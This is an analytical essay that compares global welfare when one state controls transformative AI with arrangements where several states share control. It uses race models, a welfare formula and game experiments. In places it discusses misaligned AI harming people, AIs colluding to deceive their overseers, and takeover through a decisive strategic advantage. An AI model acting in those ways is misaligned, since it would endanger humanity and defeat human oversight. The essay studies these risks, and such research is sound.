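# Expected global welfare when one state controls transformative AI and when control is shared

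## What is being compared, and how is it scored?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives, a government may well decide how to build it and what to use it for. One government might make those decisions alone, with no other able to stop it, or two or more might share control, as rivals or as partners. Writers on AI policy have argued for each arrangement, usually from the standpoint of one country's security. A more general question is which arrangement would be better for people everywhere. Answering it requires some definitions and a rule for adding up the possible harms and benefits.

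### What transformative AI would give its holder

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives the usual definition of transformative AI, which is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky acknowledged that this definition leaves a lot to judgement, and described three kinds of system that would probably qualify. The first could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly human cost. The third is AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is advanced enough to drive the transition by itself. None of these has to match people at everything, so the category is broader than artificial general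 intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a human can, or superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would count as a change "comparable to the industrial revolution". The objection is fair, and this vagueness makes it hard to forecast the year transformative AI will arrive. It is less of a problem for comparing who controls the AI, because the part of the definition that matters there is the balance of power. If AI made everyone richer without changing the military balance, who controlled it would matter much less.

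The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. The term comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* offers a more workable definition, under which an actor has such an advantage if it can unilaterally stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and plausibly has the political will to do so. The will matters because a weapon that would kill 99% of humanity might be useful to a terrorist group but would give no decisive advantage to a democracy that would never use it.

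A state can lead the world in transformative AI and still be far from dominating it if rivals can deter that state with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish "subnuclear dominance", under which a state can subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the holder's mercy. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise hold that AI confers a decisive military advantage only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. If the technology spread gradually through economies, as steam and electricity did, the leading state might never gain such an advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the necessary lead is probably large and hard to keep, because AI companies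 cannot at present stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a rival that saw the advantage coming would have strong reasons to attack first.

Under sole control, one state decides how to build and use the most capable AI, and no other state can check it. This resembles what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton: a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. But many states can share control of a singleton. A democratic world republic would be one example. Another might be the body behind an enforceable treaty for a "CERN for AI" (after the European physics laboratory). *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that such a treaty would give a decisive advantage to the participating countries' leaders collectively. Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could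 solve global coordination problems such as arms races. This supports having one centre of power but leaves open whether that centre should be one state.

### Three ways to share control

Shared control means that two or more states hold real power over the most capable AI. It covers three very different arrangements. In rival control, several states each have their own advanced AI. In a joint project, several states govern a single AI project under rules that would need careful design. In an agreed halt, states that could build more capable AI agree not to for now, and jointly police the agreement.

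A conclusion about one of these arrangements does not carry over to the others. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats a single global project as one way to end an AI race, because no competitors would remain, but warns that it would also permit a permanent concentration of power and remove the safeguards that competition provides. In these respects, a joint project is more like sole control than rivalry.

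A halt differs from the other options because it postpones the question of who controls the most capable AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments first to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI work, and then use it to impose a moratorium that might last decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as likely to kill everyone. They concede that a halt is not a complete strategy. AI development would eventually resume, perhaps through a single collaborative project, so the score of a halt includes the score of whatever follows it.

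*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models whether two self-interested states would agree to pause. It finds four situations, depending on how much the winner stands to gain and how uncertain the technology is. In the first, both states find it rational to pause, even without altruism. In the second, the only stable outcome is a race. In the third, a pause fails only for lack of coordination. In the fourth, the front-runner and its pursuer face different incentives.

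Barnett and Scher also rated four scenarios by how dangerous each is. Two are versions of rival control. In "Light-Touch", governments mostly leave AI to private companies. In "Threat of Sabotage", states keep each other's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage it.

| Scenario in Barnett and Scher | Nearest arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
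| Off Switch and Halt | Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | Attempt at sole control | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Rival control, led by companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival control under mutual threat | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are judgements by two people who favour a halt, and a reader who thinks AI is easier to control would change the ratings in the first column. The two versions of rival control differ from each other at least as much as either differs from the attempt at sole control. The table has no row for a joint project or for sole control once a state has secured it.

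### Counting everyone, and the formula

The standard of comparison is impartial, so each person's welfare counts equally, whatever their nationality. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so an outcome that is superb for citizens of the controlling state and poor for everyone else scores badly whichever of them wins. Winning adds nothing to the score in itself. Most strategic analysis treats a gain over the rival as a benefit, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the winner's advantage this way. Under the impartial standard, much of that advantage is a transfer from one group of people to another. The standard still allows a preference for one state over another as sole controller, if the preference is based on how that state would treat everybody.

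Expected welfare is the welfare of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. For every arrangement it comes to the product of two terms:

**Expected welfare = S × Q**

**S = (1 − a)(1 − m)(1 − w)**

**Q = b + (1 − b)v**

- *S*, the survival term, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe from alignment failure, misuse and war.
- *a* is the probability of an alignment failure: an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, on a scale catastrophic for humanity.
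- *m* is the probability of a misuse catastrophe, in which people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for example with pathogens or cyberattacks, given that no alignment failure occurs.
- *w* is the probability of a catastrophic war, given that neither an alignment failure nor a misuse catastrophe occurs.
- *Q*, the quality term, is average welfare if the world avoids all of these, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a benevolent outcome is 1.
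- *b* is the probability, given survival, of benevolent conduct: the controller uses its power for the good of all people, including foreigners.
- *v* is average welfare under a controller that serves itself.

An alignment failure does not require a malicious AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that developers train AI with rewards that only approximate what they want, and that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. Once in use, a system might then act quite differently and harm people as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources they need. In misuse, by contrast, the harm comes from the AI doing what someone asks.

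The conditions attached to *m* and *w* prevent the formula from counting one disaster twice. If an AI that has escaped control starts a nuclear war, the event is both an alignment failure and a war, but it counts only toward *a*. With these conditions, the three factors multiply to the exact chance of avoiding all three dangers, without assuming that the dangers are independent. The order of the factors doesn't represent the order of events, so a war that breaks out before anyone has built the AI still counts toward *w*.

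Abuse of power, in which those who control the AI use it to dominate, exploit or neglect others, affects expected welfare through *Q*. With probability *b* the controller is benevolent and the world scores 1; otherwise it scores *v*. A selfish government might let prosperity spread because it would give up little by doing so, which would make *v* fairly high. It might also run a permanent tyranny under which people would be better off never having lived, which would make *v* negative. If *v* were −1 and *b* were 0.5, *Q* would be zero and survival would be worth no more than catastrophe. When *Q* is negative, survival is on average worse than catastrophe, so a higher chance of survival lowers expected welfare.

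With several controllers, *b* is the chance that together they govern for the good of all, and *v* is the average over all other outcomes, including those where one power behaves decently and another does not. Sharing control could therefore improve *Q* without making any government kinder, if the others limited the damage a bad one could do. Bostrom describes how this works in a world of many states, where people emigrate, neighbours intervene, and a failing country falls behind and copies a better one. These protections do not exist under a bad singleton.

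The published model most similar to this formula is in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The model multiplies the chance of survival ("Surviving") by the value of the future given survival ("Flourishing"). The full expected value also includes the chance of non-survival times the future's value in that case, but this term drops out when that value is set at zero. Forethought's scale has a stricter standard for a score of 1, which stands for a best feasible future, better than 99.99% of what one thinks might happen. A score of 1 in *Q* requires only a benevolent controller, so Forethought's illustrative figure of 10% for Flourishing cannot be used for *Q*.

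The warning that survival and quality may be correlated still applies here. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. Average survival is 80% and average quality is 10%, which multiply to 8%. But multiplying survival by quality in each case and then averaging gives about 9.6%, because the well-run world survives more often. The right figure for quality is therefore the average among worlds that survive, here about 12%, which is why the definition of *b* includes "given survival".

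The formula is crude in places. It gives zero to a war that ends civilisation, but has no separate entry for a war that kills millions and leaves the survivors able to recover. Such a war can be counted only as a lower *Q*. The formula is still useful because anyone using it to argue for an arrangement must say which number the arrangement improves.

### The road to each arrangement

No state has sole control today. Comparing a secure, established monopoly with today's rivalry would count the most dangerous years for shared control but leave them out for the monopoly. The probabilities *a*, *m* and *w* therefore cover everything that happens from the present onward, both on the way to an arrangement and under it. Bostrom noted in 2005 that creating a singleton by force when opponents have significant power has its own drawbacks and risks, and that trying to prevent one can have drawbacks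 too.

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in seeking sole control. First, a race has at most one winner, which may not be the state that started it. Second, the fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could provoke a war. Third, haste takes time and money away from making AI do what its developers intend. The second danger raises *w* and the third raises *a*. The first affects *b*, which for sole control has to be an average over the possible winners, weighted by their chances of winning.

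Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for pursuing an American lead despite the risks in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a comfortable lead would improve safety because the United States could use part of it to work on alignment, then offer its rivals a deal from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then persuade China to accept its terms or disarm it without intolerable losses. The United States would also have to care enough about safety to slow down for it. Aschenbrenner is right that a long lead leaves room for caution that a narrow one does not. But this lowers *a* only if the leader has a long lead and uses it for safety, and the race to obtain that lead raises *a* in the meantime.

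A government that joins a race for transformative AI is attempting to gain sole control, and it may fail. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its value is *p* times the score of sole control plus (1 − *p*) times the score of the outcome if it fails. That outcome is most likely rival control between states that have just spent years preparing to disarm each other.

Shared control could also come about in several ways. Rival control requires the least change from the present situation, but it has to last, and one side may pull ahead. The obstacle to a joint project or a halt is distrust. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that states cannot reliably give up a military advantage while an adversary might defect, and that conclusive proof of the danger might come only with the catastrophe itself. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence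 on widely available hardware, which would make a halt harder to maintain over time.

### Who holds which view

Much of the disagreement over who should control transformative AI is about what the AI will do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into doctrines of dominance, extinction and replacement. Each doctrine implies different values for the symbols above.

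Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Once AI does AI research, they reason, even a small lead will grow, and the leader can use it to develop weapons and defences that defeat nuclear deterrence. They also assume that the operators stay in control of the system. Aschenbrenner is the clearest example of someone who holds this view. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hoped in 2024 that democracies might make their lead durable and bring about an "eternal 1991". On this view, *a* is manageable and sole control is achievable, so the outcome depends almost entirely on who wins. Amadori and colleagues note that the winning state may not remain the same state, because whoever operates a superintelligence could use it to subvert their own government. In that case, *b* would describe the conduct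 of the plotters.

Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect rapid progress, as those who hold the dominance doctrine do, but don't share their confidence that AI can be controlled. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of the danger since the early 2000s, is the best-known adherent, and Barnett and Scher clearly hold this view too. If they are right, *a* is very high whoever builds the AI, so the builder's nationality hardly matters and only a halt offers much hope.

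The replacement doctrine is the mildest and the most mixed. Its adherents, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, think AI will take over much human work, perhaps nearly all of it, but that separate states and a recognisable economy will remain. On this view *a* is close to zero and sole control is barely attainable, so the comparison becomes something like ordinary great-power politics. Many adherents also expect slower progress. That looks harder to defend now that AI agents do a crucial part of AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues see as arguably the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle.

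Few people fit one doctrine neatly. Amadori and colleagues reproduce several estimates of extinction risk, including Yudkowsky's (above 95%), Geoffrey Hinton's (50%), Amodei's (10–25%, counting deliberate misuse) and LeCun's (zero). Amodei hopes for a durable democratic lead, yet he sees a sizeable chance of extinction, which would make that lead worthless. Someone with divided opinions can score each arrangement under each doctrine and weight the results by how strongly they believe each doctrine.

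### Capability and computing power in late 2026

American companies lead, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of laboratories in China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. He points to American export controls on chips, China's immature chip industry, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting a small gap, but the two figures need not conflict, because a model can come out months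 after its rival and score nearly as well.

The American advantage in computing power depends on access to the best chips, which the United States does not fully control. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already makes it a possible cause of war. Washington has also loosened its export controls, allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China under certain conditions, as Rendall and colleagues note.

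The present world is therefore closest to rival control, though in the US competing companies, rather than the government, run the leading systems. Whether a lead of some months could turn this into sole control depends on how fast AI can improve itself. Aschenbrenner thought a few months might be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives a reason to doubt this: systems of the current kind would probably take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, long enough for several projects to advance together without any of them getting far ahead.

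## Does rivalry between states make an alignment failure more likely?

When several projects compete, each has a reason to hurry, and safety work takes time, so rival control could raise *a*, the probability of an alignment failure. This is probably the most common argument for letting one state control transformative AI. Since 2013, economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races, most of them about companies. The models help to explain when competition makes developers reckless, but the percentages they produce depend heavily on the percentages their builders assume.

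### The original race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave the argument its standard form. Their race works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has some skill at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
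4. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because at equal safety levels its own success is worth *e* more to it than a rival's. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and would now run an extra risk of ε. Gain and cost balance at

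**s = μ / (e × n)**

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

When two teams are bitter enemies (enmity *e* = 1) and the importance of skill, μ, is 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the danger for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five. A higher μ also helps, because skill then decides more of the race and a team gains less by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, the race depends almost entirely on who skimps most, so the teams take almost no precautions.

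Knowing more about the teams' skill can increase the risk. For two bitter enemies with μ at 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows either's skill, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. However, when enmity and μ are both low, full information can be safer than private information. When teams know only their own skill and μ is high, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

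The model assumes that total safety is possible and that precautions have no drawback except losing ground to rivals. A team with no rivals therefore takes full precautions, and the risk is zero. A real monopolist might be impatient or overconfident, or might not know how to align its AI. The model leaves out these dangers and covers only the danger that competition adds.

### Does fear of catastrophe stop a race?

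Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, which is strange if the disaster might kill everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops this assumption. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser of a safe race gets only part of that. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The 15% figure comes from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control.

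A small example shows how the payoffs work. Let the two states be equally capable, so that each wins half the time if both make the same choice. Let a state that races against a pausing rival win 70% of the time (the settings in the paper's charts imply between 68% and 82%). And let catastrophe count as 0 for now. The payoffs to one state are then:

| The state's choice | Rival's choice | Loser forfeits 0.2 | Loser forfeits 0.8 |
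|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Race | Pause | 0.835 | 0.655 |
| Pause | Race | 0.776 | 0.419 |
| Race | Race | 0.765 | 0.51 |

If the loser forfeits 0.2, a joint pause gives each state 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Racing alone gives 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.835, so neither state has a reason to break the pause. If the loser forfeits 0.8, a joint pause gives 0.60 and racing alone gives 0.655, so each state has a reason to race. Staying paused while the rival races gives only 0.419, so both race and each gets 0.51. Both would have preferred the pause, and the rest of the world now faces a 15% chance of catastrophe. Breaking the pause becomes worthwhile once the loser forfeits more than 0.525. Anything that reduces the loser's loss, such as a credible promise to share the benefits, can therefore lower *a* without technical progress on safety.

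Catastrophe could instead be valued below 0. If the loser forfeits 0.8, a joint pause becomes stable once the value of catastrophe falls to −0.52, a loss about half as large as the gain from a safe win. But mutual racing also remains stable until that value falls to about −2. Between these two values either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. A government that thinks extinction is many times worse than victory is good should pause whatever its rival does.

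"Pausing" in these formulas still ends with one of the states building superintelligence safely, so it is more like careful development than the decades-long moratorium that Barnett and Scher want. The model also treats each state as a single rational actor that chooses once, and it leaves out anything that happens after the first state succeeds, although the loser might go on to build its own system.

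Tan (2026) is much more pessimistic, arguing in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a race can lead rational players to deploy even though they expect to lose by it on average. Suppose the race is already under way and a player expects its rival to deploy soon. The chance of global ruin is the same whichever of them deploys first, so the player's decision depends only on the prize, which goes to the first to deploy. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". The region grows as ruin gets worse, because more deployments have a negative expected value while the reason to deploy first stays the same. Tan also argues that small disasters would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

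The two models differ over what one side achieves by holding back. In the worked example, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 30% of the time, and wins safely, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to 10.5%. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if a catastrophe would do enough harm. In Tan's model, restraint by one side does not reduce the risk. Tan notes a further difference from a model by three researchers connected with RAND, an American research institute. In that model, restraint can be stable if misalignment would do more harm than the first mover would gain, but the players choose before the race begins. The cancellation is most convincing for the last weeks of a close race, when a rival is about to deploy something equally dangerous. It is less convincing over several years, when one government's caution can influence another's.

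*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models that longer period. In the model, two profit-seeking companies continually choose how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, representing progress in alignment research and institutions. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, both companies face an ongoing risk of a disaster that ends all their profits. Each company can see what the other has done and respond.

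The outcome depends on where that risk lies relative to two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. Above the upper one, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing (advancing no faster than the safety threshold) are possible. The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of maximum development speed, α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. In one of the paper's examples, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the risk of 0.9 falls between them. Both companies would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race gets a payoff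 of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing on.

Low risk here means low risk per unit of time. If a race continues forever above the threshold, risk keeps accumulating, so a danger small enough to ignore each year can make disaster nearly certain. Faster safety research and greater patience make cooperation easier. Secrecy makes it harder, because a company that can hide its internal models until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle region, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. By contrast, information increased the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose once and cannot punish anybody. When players can respond, they can enforce an agreement to go slowly because they can see each other's progress.

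### How much danger does a race add?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three AI companies, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common rule that sets the pace for all three, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%. If the input is 25% instead, the chance under the common rule is about 4%.

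The three companies move faster than they would if they chose a pace together, for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest, and each hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. A racing company therefore accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as a common rule would require. The prize matters more when AI is very dangerous, accounting for 65% of the added risk in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case, averaged over the two orders in which the incentives can be removed.

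The chance of catastrophe in the main case also depends on the number of companies. It is 53% with two and 81% with four or five. If one of the three companies slows to the coordinated pace by itself, the others slow somewhat, but the risk falls only to 57%. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies put more of the remainder into speed, so the risk falls only to 54%.

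Slowing down helps in Gan's model only because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime, and what they learn makes every later system less dangerous. In a version of the model without that learning, a slower pace only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow development. Someone who thinks researchers can make real progress on alignment only by working with the most advanced systems will expect less benefit from a slower race.

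Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more companies mean more danger. In their model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, a larger share of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they all race even though they would be better off, on average, if nobody ever reached AGI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few competitors they can also make it safer, because companies spend some of them on safety. Restricting chips therefore does not always make AGI safer.

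Some people who favour a single controller say that rivalry would destroy more than 90% of the future's potential value. The models support this only under extreme assumptions. In Gan's main case, racing cuts the chance of survival from 94% to 25%, a loss of nearly three quarters. In the milder case the loss is about 22%, and in the moratorium model it is 15%. In the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, two bitter enemies would lose 90% through alignment failure alone only if μ were below 0.2, which means that recklessness rather than skill would decide the race almost entirely. Rivalry might also destroy value through war or a worse peace, but those losses need separate arguments.

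### From companies to states

Only *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is specifically about states. Tan's players can be states or companies, and Armstrong and colleagues write about "teams". The other three models describe companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Some differences make states safer racers than companies. Fewer states can compete, and two racers are safer than five in most of these models. A state also has more to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a company only its future profits, and they note that companies that cared about the wider losses would find it easier to slow down. A government that cares about its own population should take some of those wider losses into account, even if it gives no weight to foreigners.

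Other differences make states more dangerous than companies. States have more to lose by coming second, since they may fear for their independence, while a company may still keep some customers. States are also better at keeping secrets. Most importantly, no higher authority can order states to follow a common rule, as a government can order its companies. Rendall and colleagues point out that this kind of regulation is hard to achieve beyond a state's borders. They add that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

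Some officials in Washington already show signs of this attitude. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Lawfare reports. He was ordering the military to adopt AI, so he probably didn't have in mind systems that could threaten humanity. But Vice President Vance used similar reasoning about AI development in general when he warned that a pause for safety might leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-mediated AI. These statements indicate how officials view the trade-off, but not how much safety work the rivalry has displaced.

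The assumption that companies share a fixed pool of resources does not apply well to states. If one American company splits in two, each half has fewer chips. A Chinese national project has its own chips, so closing it would reduce the world's total spending on both speed and safety. Gan's model resembles rivalry between states more closely in this respect, because each competitor has its own computing power.

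### People and language models in a simulated race

Researchers can't run controlled experiments on real races to build transformative AI, so some study games played for points instead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up about 340 people. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately earned them more points. After the fifth round, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front either won a large prize or lost everything. The chance of losing everything rose with how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

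The researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and people's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. After seeing the data, the researchers looked for other patterns and found that players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and also when they were falling behind. The first effect is fairly solid. The second is weaker, since it reached statistical significance in only one of two similar analyses. Because neither effect was predicted in advance, a new experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them.

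Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. People had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although a simple reading of the theory predicts that it would. The models may not have understood the game well, however. One small model, tested in detail, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game correctly only 22% of the time. Changing the labels on the choices could also change its behaviour.

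Neither experiment tests whether rivalry causes alignment failures, because every player had a rival and there was no group without one for comparison. The setback also hit only the winner who had taken the risks, while a misaligned AI would harm everyone. At most, the results with people suggest that one side is more likely to be careless after the other has been, which fits the conditional strategies in the newer models. They may also suggest that the side that is behind is more likely to gamble.

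### Is one winner the remedy?

The models support having a single decision set the pace of development to avoid a dangerous race, and control by one state is only one way to do that. In Gan's formula, a developer with no rivals chooses the same speed as three developers under a binding common rule, and the risk is 6% in both cases. An agreed halt would also end the race for as long as it lasted, and so would a joint project that included every serious competitor, if states could set one up.

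Gan's figures can also be used to estimate the risk of racing for sole control. The race takes 18 months at full speed, and a quarter of the accumulated danger falls in the first 15. If a state raced for those 15 months, then somehow secured its monopoly and slowed down, the chance of catastrophe up to that point would be about 29%, and some danger would still lie ahead. That is far lower than the 75% from racing to the end, but much higher than the 6% from a common rule at the start. A state that secured its monopoly before the dangerous period began would avoid this risk.

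The best case for sole control is therefore an early and comfortable lead. A model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support. When everyone's skill is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. In a race between bitter enemies, with enmity set at 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 takes 70% of the maximum risk, while a leader ahead by 1 takes none. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also finds that racing is most tempting when two states are nearly level. Both results favour the long American lead that Aschenbrenner wants, but the United States is now only some months ahead and would have to race to extend its lead.

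If one state won sole control, its own companies would still be racing each other. In Gan's main case, three companies reach a 75% chance of catastrophe without any foreign competitor. The state would have to slow its companies down. It would have the legal power to do so, which no one has over rival states, and it could no longer cite foreign competition as a reason not to. Current practice is not very encouraging. In September 2026 six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and outside audits, but Gan notes that it is voluntary and does not limit speed.

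Rivalry may also improve safety in a way the race models leave out, because competitors have a motive to find and publicise each other's failures. In 1986 workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow had admitted the accident. A state with sole control of AI could hide a near-disaster from its own public and from foreign scientists who might have helped. But outsiders can expose only what they can observe, and a laboratory's test results are easier to hide than radiation that drifts across borders. Exposure also improves safety only if it changes someone's behaviour. If Tan is right that a small disaster would not slow a race, then knowing about a rival's near-disaster would not slow it either, and might even tempt a government to exploit the rival's setback.

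A related argument is that independently designed AIs could check one another. If two states build separate systems, one might be well aligned even if the other is not, and people could side with the aligned one in a conflict. Independent systems could also review each other's work, and they seem less likely to collude to deceive their overseers than copies of one system. But building two systems also raises the chance that at least one is misaligned.

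Suppose each AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned, independently of the other. With one AI, the risk is 20%. With two, there is a 4% chance that both are misaligned and a 32% chance that exactly one is. Two are therefore safer only if the aligned AI stops the misaligned one in more than half of the cases where they differ. This threshold is one half whatever the chance of misalignment. It also stays the same if the failures are correlated, as they probably would be, since developers use similar methods and some train their models on the output of others. Correlation only reduces both the benefit and the harm of a second AI.

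It is hard to say whether a good AI would succeed that often. It might have the help of most governments and most of the world's computing power. But attack may be easier than defence, and a misaligned AI would not have to avoid harming people. The good AI would also have to succeed more often if the two states were racing. If racing raises each system's chance of misalignment from 20% to 30%, the good AI has to stop the bad one about 74% of the time for two systems to be as safe as a single system built without a race.

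A single government with sole control could still get independently designed systems by paying two separate teams to build them and having each team examine the other's. Because the teams would not be racing to finish first, the government would get much of the benefit of diversity with less haste. But no competitor would push it to accept the extra expense, and the same officials would decide what to do when one system reported a fault in the other.

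## Does having more controllers make misuse more likely?

The simplest reason to expect less misuse under sole control is that fewer holders mean fewer chances of a disaster. Suppose each of *n* holders independently causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the probability of a misuse catastrophe is

**m = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

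If *p* is 1%, the total is about 2% for two holders, 5% for five and 18% for twenty. Moving from one holder to two lowers the chance of survival by about 1%, much less than the 15% reduction from racing in the moratorium model. Moving from one to twenty lowers it by about 17%.

The formula assumes that the holders' disasters are independent. Often they would not be, since one flaw in widely used software could let the same thieves into every country's laboratories. Such correlation lowers the total chance of at least one disaster, because the disasters tend to happen together. With twenty holders, the total is 1% if they all fail together or not at all, and 20% if no two failures ever coincide. With two holders, it ranges only from 1% to 2%, so correlation hardly matters.

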